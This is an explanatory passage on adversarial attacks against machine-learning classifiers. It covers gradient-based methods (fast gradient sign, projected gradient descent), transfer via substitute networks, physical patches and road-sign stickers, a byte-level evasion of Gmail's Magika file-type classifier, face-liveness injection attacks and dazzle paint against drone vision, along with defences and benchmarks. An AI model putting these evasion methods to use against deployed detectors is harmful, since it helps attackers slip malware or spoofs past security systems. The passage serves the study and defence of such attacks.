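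Besides tolerating an attack or hardening the classifier, a defender can, according to Samsinger and colleagues, raise the attacker's costs, reduce his reward or punish him, for instance through the law. The "missing lever" in the title of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) is audit risk. In the spam example, suppose the company inspects one delivered message in a hundred and can charge the sender $1 if it is disguised spam. The expected penalty is 1 cent per disguised message, which removes the spammer's profit at a threshold of 5, and the honest messages between 4 and 5 are still delivered. But the company has to be able to find the sender and make him pay, which is realistic for a bank with its own customers and much less so for a mail company with anonymous spammers.

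## Adversarial examples

A spammer who tones down his sales pitch loses sales, but someone who wants to deceive an image classifier can sometimes do it while barely changing the image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* with a neural network, a classifier built from layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step between layers. They took photographs that the network labelled correctly and changed them so slightly that a person could hardly tell. The network then labelled them "ostrich", whatever they showed. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the typical change to a pixel was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

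### Two definitions

Szegedy and colleagues called these images adversarial examples and defined them by a search. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, the attacker looks for the smallest change *r* such that

*f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

where *f* is the classifier and *x* + *r* is still a valid image. The size of *r* is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. An adversarial example in this sense starts from an input that the classifier gets right, differs from it very little, and always succeeds.

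Ian Goodfellow, the co-author who coined the term, later argued in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) for widening it to cover any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The change need not be small, and there need not be an original image. One of his examples is a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model described only as "material". He judges mistakes against the correct answer rather than human perception, because optical illusions fool people too. An input that fails to fool the model also counts, so researchers can report an error rate on adversarial examples.

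*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopted the wider definition, which includes an artificial finger and a banned gambler's false beard, though neither is a tiny change to something the classifier already got right. Under the narrow definition, a vendor can truthfully call a face recogniser "robust to adversarial examples" even if any false beard defeats it.

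### Why small changes can be enough

Suppose a linear classifier adds up 1,000 weighted inputs, such as the brightness of 1,000 pixels. Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker can change each input by at most 0.05. If he raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.05 and lowers the others by 0.05, each change adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the total, and together they add 5.

If a coin toss decided whether to raise or lower each input, most of the changes would cancel out. The total would typically shift by 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16. The chosen change shifts the total about 32 times as far as the random one, although both move every input by the same amount.

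Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the argument in general form. A linear classifier with weights *w* gives inputs *x* the score *w*·*x*, and changing the inputs by *η* adds *w*·*η* to the score. If no input can change by more than *ε*, the attacker's best choice is *η* = *ε* sign(*w*), which raises the score by *εmn*, where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average absolute weight. A random change of the same size shifts the score by about *εm*√*n* if the weights are similar in size, so the attacker's change has about √*n* times the effect. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, √*n* is about 390.

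Whether a shift of 5 changes the label depends on how widely ordinary scores are spread. If the 1,000 inputs vary independently, each by about 0.3, their variations also mostly cancel out, and scores typically differ from their average by only about 1. Real pixels vary together, so real scores spread more widely, but the attacker still has the advantage that all his changes push the score in the same direction.

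Szegedy and colleagues saw the same contrast between random and chosen changes in real networks. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still labeled about half correctly. When they added changes chosen to mislead the network, about a sixteenth as large as the noise, it labeled none correctly. Testing a classifier on images with random noise therefore gives little idea of how it will do against an attacker.

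### How an attacker finds the right change

In a deep network, the attacker can't read the best direction off the weights, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. But over a short enough distance a curve is nearly straight. For each pixel, he can calculate how fast the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, rises as the pixel gets brighter. The list of these rates is called the gradient. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by *ε* in whichever direction increases the loss:

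*x*′ = *x* + *ε* sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub>*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)).

Here *J* is the loss, *θ* represents the network's parameters and *y* is the correct label. The method is easy to run because developers already use the same kind of calculation for training. At *ε* = 0.25, the changes to handwritten digits are visible but leave the digits easy to read. One network misclassified 89.4% of these altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

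A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps. It recalculates the gradient after each step and, if any pixel has changed by more than the allowed amount, brings that pixel back within the limit.

Both methods require access to the network, but an attacker without access can build a substitute and hope that images that fool it also fool the target. When Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to fool one network, a second network with fewer internal units got 20% of them wrong, while larger random changes caused it no errors. Error rates for other pairs of networks ranged from 2% to 87%. Designing images to fool several substitutes at once makes success more likely. Goodfellow reproduces an experiment in which images were designed to fool four networks, and a fifth network that the attacker had not used classified at most 6% of them correctly. The attacker never has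 to query the target, so a company would not detect the attack by watching for suspicious probing.

### Training against attacks, and proving that they fail

An obvious defence is to train the network on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with images of digits, creating new attacks as the network changed, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on randomly altered digits left the error rate between 86% and 91%. When the defended network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

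Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this defence, known as adversarial training, as a minimum over a maximum:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>*δ* ∈ *S*</sub> *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

The set *S* contains every change *δ* that the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the highest loss *L* that an attacker can cause with an allowed change. The developer then looks for internal numbers *θ* that minimize the average of these worst losses, which is the outer minimum. In practice, developers attack each batch of training images with projected gradient descent, adjust the network to label the attacked versions correctly, and repeat. Like the spam filter built to account for disguises, the network is trained on changes an opponent would make.

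If the worst loss were low everywhere, no allowed attack could succeed, but developers can't try every change. They know only that their own search found nothing worse, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack may lower. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later researchers found weaker than first reported. One common mistake is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the network's errors. Attackers can still exploit those errors with images built using a substitute network.

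A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given input, no allowed change will alter the label. For the linear classifier with 1,000 weights, no allowed change can move the score by more than 5, so an input that scores more than 5 away from the threshold is certain to keep its label. For a deep network, software can calculate limits on each internal value, layer by layer. These limits get looser with each layer and soon include combinations that can't occur, so developers have to train the network specially to keep them tight. Another method, randomised smoothing, labels many noisy copies of an input and uses the most common label. A large enough majority guarantees, with high probability, that no change below a certain size would change the result.

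### Robust accuracy beside ordinary accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published models with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Its largest track uses CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range. The best model on this track, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), was trained on 300 million synthetic images.

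| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Certified network from 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64%, of which 32.24% proved |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The certified network's score can hardly fall, but the others' scores may. One model initially scored 75.28%, above the current leader, but an attack adapted to its design reduced its score to 73.10%.

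ImageNet has larger photographs than CIFAR-10 and 1,000 classes, and the usual test lets attackers make changes only half as large. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a strong robust model with 79.7% accuracy on ordinary images and 62.3% on attacked ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models with undefended models of the same design and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended models reach 99.5% accuracy on ordinary images.

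These figures change how common attacks must be for hardening to be worthwhile. Compared with RobustBench's undefended network, the network of Mądry and colleagues loses 7.6 points of ordinary accuracy and gains 44 under attack, so it makes fewer errors overall only if attacks make up more than about 15% of inputs. The current leader loses 1.1 points and gains 73.7, which lowers the break-even share to about 1.5%. If the alternative is a model with 99.5% ordinary accuracy that fails under every attack, the leader's break-even share is about 7%. All three results count all errors as equally bad.

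They also assume that attackers follow the benchmark's rules. Gilmer and colleagues took the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks under the original rules, and changed only background pixels, by as much as they liked. People could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy was 0%. Drawing a random line across the digit also fooled the network, typically within six tries.

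Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that existing methods would need about 10³⁰ calculations to reach human performance on CIFAR-10, which would take 25,000 high-end processors some 3,000 years.

### Rival explanations

The linear derivation explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces networks with this weakness. Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as rare pockets in the space of possible images, which random sampling would almost never hit. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to linearity. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, and an attack that treats the network as linear works very well. Linearity also accounts for transfer, since networks that learn similar weights are most vulnerable to changes in similar directions. But it can't be the full explanation, because Mądry and colleagues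 found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient, which would not work on a truly linear model.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the training data. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, they call a feature *f* useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) over all images *x* is above zero, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if this average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Suppose a faint texture is slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. The texture is useful to a classifier but not robustly useful, because an attacker can erase or reverse it without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network learns the texture along with the ears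 and whiskers.

In the experiment that best supports this view, researchers took each training image, such as a photograph of a dog, chose a new label at random, such as "cat", and changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then stored the image under "cat". Almost all the labels in the resulting collection looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained on it did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Only the tiny changes connected the pictures with their labels, so those changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

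In a second experiment, the researchers took the opposite approach and built a training set that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with considerable robustness. When they built the set from an ordinary network's features instead, the resulting network had almost no robustness.

The mislabelled images show that networks use predictive patterns people can't see. The evidence is strong because the researchers controlled what the network could learn from. It doesn't show that every adversarial example relies on such patterns, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher built some from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning flaws specific to one set of weights.

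Researchers also disagree about what the invisible patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful features, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) supports a link between the patterns and things people recognise. Attacks on many networks each produced changes to the same photograph of a tree frog. Averaging these changes removed much of the noise and revealed frog-like shapes. Subtracting the shapes from the photograph changed one network's answer from "tree frog", at 87.5% confidence, to "African chameleon", at 81%.

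Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a more recent, geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was over 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the results varied in. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the images generated for the cat class varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20. Because the region of images that the network classifies as cats extends in nearly every direction, it passes close to almost any image, including photographs of dogs. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region gains dimensions.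 Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions were more robust.

The same pattern appeared in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Its regions had more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, and a string of random letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". Training on text and images together had evidently not removed the problem. But the measurement may be partly circular. If a small adjustment can turn noise into an image that the model confidently classifies as a cat, the images collected this way will still be mostly noise, and so will vary in nearly every direction. The correlation therefore does not show whether high dimension causes the weakness or is another symptom of it.

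### Printed turtles and altered road signs

An attack on an image file may fail when someone prints the image and photographs it, because the camera's angle, distance and lighting alter the pixels. In 2017 Anish Athalye and colleagues at MIT addressed this by searching for a pattern that worked on average over many simulated views. They 3D-printed a turtle with the pattern on its shell, and an image classifier labelled it a rifle from most angles. Other researchers printed a patch that made a classifier output "toaster" when the patch lay beside a banana, and put stickers on stop signs so that recognition models missed or misread them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving conditions.

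Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs, which succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time on the academic models their inventors had used. They then tried the attacks on four car models from leading brands, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs and no inside knowledge of the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two worked every time, giving an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. The low average therefore understates the risk to the affected cars.

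One reason for the failures is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a stop sign, and a sticker hides the sign with a probability of 90% each time. The sticker succeeds on all ten only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs only one success, so a 10% chance each time is enough to succeed in about 65% of cases. Real video frames are not independent, but the asymmetry remains. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model completely.

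### What real attackers are free to do

The stickers fall outside the narrow definition because any driver can see them. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom an attacker may have.

| Attacker's freedom | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | The photographs labelled "ostrich" |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed to get past a copyright filter |
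| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor whose disguise gets past a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still advertises, or a virus that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief's attempts to unlock a stolen phone that checks faces |

The people watching the boxing match want the pirate to succeed, so they don't mind an odd border around the picture. The guards want to keep the banned visitor out, but they have never seen his undisguised face, so it doesn't matter how much he has changed it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make an altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

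"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" argues that unrealistic assumptions about attackers undermine the security claims of most of the defence literature. Well over fifty of the papers it surveys use essentially the same game, in which the attacker receives a random image from a test set and may alter it only by a small numerical amount. A real attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down without knowing any machine learning, and a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can obscure his number plate. Numerical size is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change by the usual measures.

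The simplest challenge is the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. The robust ImageNet model with 79.7% accuracy on ordinary images misclassifies about one photograph in five, so the attacker needs about five attempts on average and can then reuse the mistake. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy reduces the number of attempts needed.

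Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with this part of the argument, and the paper includes his dissent. In his view, security depends on how easily an attacker can find, repeat and transfer an error. Gradient attacks produce errors reliably, even if the misclassified images are a negligible share of all possible images.

Goodfellow also defends the small-change game as basic research and compares it to the fruit fly in genetics. People can't label every possible image, but an image very close to a photograph of a cat almost certainly still shows a cat, so researchers can automatically score a classifier on images outside the data set. They keep the changes small so that they know the right answer, and the changes don't have to be invisible to people. Goodfellow agrees that the game doesn't model most practical security problems.

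This defence of the research does not answer the criticism of its security claims, which people with access to deployed systems support. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users. They concluded that the most-studied attacks were not a significant concern for those systems, and that cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. Only real cases can show which methods attackers actually use. They also found that physical attacks tended to work in some video frames and fail in others, and that this inconsistency could serve as a warning sign.

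But Gilmer and colleagues go too far when they say that any loss of ordinary accuracy should count as a loss of security. A copyright filter that makes a few more ordinary mistakes may be the better choice if it also stops an easy trick that thousands of pirates use. We would have to test whether a defence against tiny changes would stop such a trick, and the digits with altered backgrounds give us reason to doubt it.

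### How far people are fooled

People resist most of these attacks, but not all. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which images built to fool ordinary networks also misled people who saw them only briefly. Images built to fool robust networks can mislead people even when they have extra time to look, perhaps because such an attack has to alter features that people also rely on.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked a small group of people to label attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model, and they estimate that human accuracy under attack would be about 90%. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had altered the tiny photograph so much that the original label no longer fitted. The leading model's 73.71% is therefore closer to human performance than it looks. A network that agreed with people about every image would still lose about ten points, because the benchmark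 keeps the original labels.

Robust networks still place the boundaries between categories differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each labelled differently by two robust networks, for instance as "lion" by one and "golden retriever" by the other. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two agreed with the person on every picture, so this result shows only that none of the four tested networks was clearly closer to people than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people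 agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

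## How systems in use are deceived

Most research attacks on neural networks start from the gradient of the network's loss. In the 2022 position paper "Real attackers don't compute gradients", Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued that people who attack working systems use simpler tactics, and that security teams have therefore given defences against computed attacks a low priority. If they are right, much of the research on robust accuracy measures protection against attacks that are rare in practice.

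### The dispute over gradients

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, accept the factual part of this claim. They know of very few cases in which a real attacker used gradients to do a specific harm to a system in use, although researchers have published such attacks for over ten years. The usual explanation is that attackers have easier methods. To fool an image classifier, for example, they can change a picture's brightness or contrast, or keep submitting pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Evtimov and colleagues, working inside companies with millions of users, reached a similar view.

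Computed attacks may be more common than the few reported cases suggest, because a successful one produces a file that passes the filter just as a harmless file does. The attack is reported only if somebody later discovers the harm and traces it back to the classifier. When Microsoft researchers interviewed 28 organisations in 2020, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Without such tools, an organisation is badly placed to notice an attack, let alone work out how the attacker made it. A better reason to expect few computed attacks is the effort they take, since an attacker who can succeed by blurring a logo has no reason to compute gradients. But this only predicts that attackers will avoid gradients where easier methods work, and in some systems using gradients may be the easiest method.

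The sceptics have a strong case in network intrusion detection, which means watching traffic on a computer network for signs of an attack. The attacker usually can't see the classifier, which sits inside the victim's network and can't be queried by outsiders. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) concede that an attacker with access to the gradients is highly unrealistic in practice. They still assume that access in about 2,200 experiments, reasoning that a detector that survives such an attacker should survive a weaker one.

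Their networks had one to five hidden layers and used 12 to 123 features of the traffic. Deeper networks were easier to fool on average under all three attack methods tested. Above 30 features, networks with more features were also easier to fool, which is consistent with many small changes adding up when they all push a score the same way. A shallow network with fewer features did better than deeper networks that had gone through adversarial training. But 12 features were too few, because even on undisguised attacks the shallowest network's recall, roughly the share of attacks it catches, was 94.7% with 12 features, compared with 99.9% with 30.

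These results are useful for building a detector, but they can't show what attackers do. The simulated attacker edits the features directly, while a real one has to send traffic that produces those features and still carries out the attack. A detector could do well in all 2,200 experiments yet be unable to detect an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

### Thirteen bytes and Gmail

Nasr and colleagues looked for a working system where a computed attack would be the easier method, and found one in Gmail. Most of them worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and the Gmail team gave permission in advance.

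Gmail scans attachments for malware (malicious software) in stages, because running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive. A fast check first looks for signs of known malware. If it finds none, other software identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDF documents or Windows programs. One of the tools used to identify file types is Magika, a neural network that Google also makes publicly available. Magika predicts the type from 1,536 bytes taken from the beginning, middle and end of the file, and does not assess whether the file is dangerous.

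Magika identified the types of ordinary files better than the earlier rules did. Google reported a 12% improvement on a standard combined measure of accuracy, and said that 11% more files reached a specialised scanner as a result. Magika's developers had said openly that they hadn't designed it to withstand adversarial examples, but Gmail, which added it for its accuracy, came to depend on it to do so for some types of file.

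The researchers first tested Magika alone, on 1,130 files, ten of each type it then recognised. They adapted a published method for attacking language models and allowed it to change any byte, even if the file would no longer open. Changing five bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases. They then tested seven common formats, including PDF and Word documents, changing only parts of the file that don't affect how it works. Changing 13 bytes still misled Magika 90% of the time, and with no limit on the number of bytes, the attack succeeded every time.

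The 90% figure refers only to the sorting step, not to the share of disguised malware that got through Gmail, although the study's abstract could suggest otherwise by combining the figure with the claim that the researchers could send malware over Gmail. The only evidence about Gmail as a whole is one malicious PDF that the researchers successfully sent to a second account of their own. They had picked a file that popular antivirus programs did not detect. They also had to send it without its filename extension, because Gmail has separate rules based on file names. A file without an extension may not open on the recipient's computer, but this one opened normally on a version of Linux. Nasr and colleagues checked that the files in this demonstration still worked as malware, but did not check every format.

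One delivered file is enough to establish that the route existed. How much damage a weak sorting step can do is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose the right scanner catches 99% of malicious files and the wrong scanner catches 10%. If 0.5% of malicious files go to the wrong scanner by accident, the system misses about 1.4% of them. If an attacker can send 90% of his files to the wrong scanner, it misses 81%. In symbols, with *m* the share of files misrouted and *d*<sub>r</sub> and *d*<sub>w</sub> the detection rates of the right and wrong scanners, the share missed is

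(1 − *m*)(1 − *d*<sub>r</sub>) + *m*(1 − *d*<sub>w</sub>).

Improving the right malware scanner from 99% to 99.9% would leave the second figure at 81%, since hardly any of the attacker's files reach that scanner. The component that chooses the scanner therefore needs the same scrutiny as the scanners, even though people rarely think of it as a security product.

The attack was easy because Gmail was running the same network that Google had published, so an attacker could calculate the gradients on his own computer. Retraining the network and keeping the new version private gave only limited protection, because an attacker can train substitutes and design changes that fool all of them. Slightly changing how the private version selected its bytes had the same weakness. Adversarial training reduced accuracy too much. A network trained against changes of ten bytes classified 97% of ordinary files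 correctly instead of 99%, and one trained against changes of fifteen bytes fell below 90%. When the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for, nearly every attack succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues settled on a defence that scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the private network reads them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies ten or more. When the researchers tried more rounds, the network's accuracy dropped because the extra scrambling hid the patterns it relies on. One round left the network accurate and added less than a microsecond per file. An attacker can still train substitutes, but he has to guess the key, and files that fool a network trained with one key seldom fool a network trained with another.

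| Network that Gmail runs | Attacker's resources | Bytes changed | Sorting step misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the published one | The network itself | 5 | 90% |
| Retrained privately | One substitute | 10 | 35% |
| Retrained with secret scrambling | 512 substitutes | 50 | 20% |

Google put the last version into Gmail before the study came out, and the attacks it describes no longer work there.

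Attackers could exceed the 20%. Counting altered bytes makes sense for a photograph, because people also look at it, but nobody looks at the bytes of an email attachment. Nasr and colleagues say that a malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malicious, and that most common binary formats leave room for more. Enough random changes also mislead the defended network, and an attacker with several malicious files needs only one to get through. The defence does remove the advantage that the published copy gave the attacker. The researchers aimed only to stop the sorting step from being the weakest part of the system, and they seem to have succeeded against the attackers they tested.

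The Gmail study is a good but limited counterexample to Apruzzese and colleagues. It refutes the idea that using gradients is never the easiest method of attack. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner normally takes laborious work on the program itself, but here a standard method succeeded with a handful of bytes. However, it was researchers who computed the gradients, and no criminal is known to have done the same. The title of the 2022 paper may still accurately describe what attackers have done so far, yet be a poor guide for a company that publishes the model its security depends on.

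### Faces in front of the camera and behind it

Biometric spoof detection has a longer history of official testing, and testers have always assumed a physical attack. A tester holds up a photograph, plays a video on a tablet or puts on a mask, and counts how often the detector accepts the fake as a real face. The tester also counts how often the detector rejects real people.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran such a test on 82 programs from 45 developers and published the results in 2023. The programs had to find spoofs in ordinary images, without special sensors. NIST tried nine kinds of attack, from elaborate masks of another person to a photograph held up to the camera, and covered both impostors and concealers. Some programs were good at detecting two or three kinds, but none detected all nine. As in the ISO/IEC example of the tenth fake, a high average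 would mislead a buyer. NIST also found that programs did better in combination than alone, as one would expect if they missed different attacks.

A fraudster opening a bank account from home can also bypass the camera. The bank's app asks for a live video of his face, but he owns the phone or computer that takes it, so he can use software to feed a synthetic video into the app as though the camera had recorded it. Specialists call this an injection attack. Tests of presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a mask or photograph, don't cover it, so a bank whose system gets a perfect score on them may still be vulnerable. For this reason, the European standards body CEN published a specification in 2024 for testing defences against injection attacks.

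Injection also makes it easier to impersonate many people. A realistic mask takes skill and materials for every face, and the impostor has to wear it well. Once somebody has a program that makes synthetic videos, faking the next victim's face takes little extra work or money. The defender has to establish that the signal came from a real camera, which is a different problem from judging whether a face looks alive. A border gate is much less exposed to injection, because the state owns the camera and a traveller can't reach its wiring.

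### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs began to circulate of Russian army trucks covered in bold white stripes. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, counted at least two designs, one like a zebra and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered most of each truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Ukraine was then sending attack drones against supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. These drones included the American-made Hornet, a polystyrene aircraft that reportedly costs $6,000. Software on such a drone can reportedly flag possible targets, and once an operator selects one, the drone steers itself into it.

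The pattern looks like the dazzle camouflage that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. A submarine commander had to estimate a ship's course and speed before firing a torpedo, and dazzle's clashing shapes were meant to spoil that estimate rather than hide the ship. With the trucks, the observer is a classifier rather than a person. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the images used to train the classifier.

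Humphreys also thought that any particular paint job would work only briefly. People can easily recognize the striped trucks, so the Ukrainians can label thousands of pictures of them and retrain the classifier. The Russians can then change the pattern, and the cycle starts again. Dalvi and colleagues found the same alternation between their spammer, who changed words, and their filter.

The mechanism is plausible, but Newdick says the paint's effectiveness remains to be seen, and neither Newdick nor RFE/RL describes a drone that flew past a striped truck because of its stripes. Even the purpose of the stripes is an inference, though a strong one, based on Russian military bloggers and outside experts rather than on any statement from the units that did the painting. One of the bloggers doubted that the stripes would affect modern algorithms, according to a France 24 article republished as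 Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) states that experts confirm the patterns can throw off optical systems, but the laboratory is Humphreys's own and repeats his remarks to RFE/RL, so it adds no second opinion or measurement.

The paint probably has little effect. Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, and Branka Marijan of the Centre for International Governance Innovation told France 24 that stripes do very little against a sensor that detects engine heat. The paint also makes a truck much easier for a person to see, and Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. Newdick therefore presumes the paint is meant for the search phase, when software scans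 the roads, and thinks it has value only where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching.

The two effects can cancel. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software flags 90% of plain trucks and an operator watching the same video independently notices 20% of them. Together they find 92%. If stripes reduce the software's rate to 30% but raise the operator's to 60%, they find 72% of striped trucks, and the paint has helped. If the operator instead notices 90% of striped trucks, they find 93%, slightly more than if the Russians had left the trucks green. The result depends on how closely the operator is watching. An operator who supervises several drones at once, as RFE/RL says the Hornet may allow, will notice less.

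Newdick adds that drones could learn to target the stripes. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so stripes that fooled one classifier would help another that was trained to look for them. But Marijan warned that training too aggressively on one pattern could make the system flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, pointed out that a developer who trains a system on military buses doesn't want it to generalise to school buses, so the target category has to stay narrow. This protects civilians, but the system can then miss a truck that looks odd. Widening the category so that a repainted truck still counts risks more false alarms, and a false alarm may kill a bus full of children. Choosing a threshold involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

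How long a pattern stays effective is also less certain than the phrase "brief shelf life" implies. Newdick notes that developers can train quickly on simulated images instead of waiting for thousands of real photographs. But nobody knows how hard it would be to prepare for an unlimited supply of patterns, and repainting a truck is cheap. RFE/RL reported the swirling design within days of the first zebra stripes and took it as a possible sign that the patterns were already evolving, though the difference may equally reflect the tastes of two workshops. Brave1 said that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new camouflage but declined to give specifics.

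In 2023, before the striped trucks appeared, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above when there are tyres on it. Newdick treats this as confirmation that the tyres were there to confuse missiles that compare a target with a stored image. Moore's remark, given as an example in a talk about AI and its data, is good evidence that the tyres affect vision models, but Moore didn't say that any missile had missed a bomber.

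### Dummies and decoys

Stripes are a form of concealment. Both sides in Ukraine also use decoys, and there is better evidence that these work, because a successful decoy draws fire. War on the Rocks describes footage from early in the war of Russian tanks firing on a Ukrainian trench south of Kharkiv that held mannequins. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, according to a Ukrainian official. The figure comes from the side that benefits from it, but officials can at least count missile strikes on decoys.

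In those cases, people chose the targets, or may have chosen them. Dummies meant to fool machines are more recent and harder to assess. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, reported in November that Russian forces were putting mannequins in trenches. An AI system could plausibly mistake a mannequin for a soldier and waste ammunition on it, but that doesn't show that one has. A drone pilot watching a screen could also make the same mistake.

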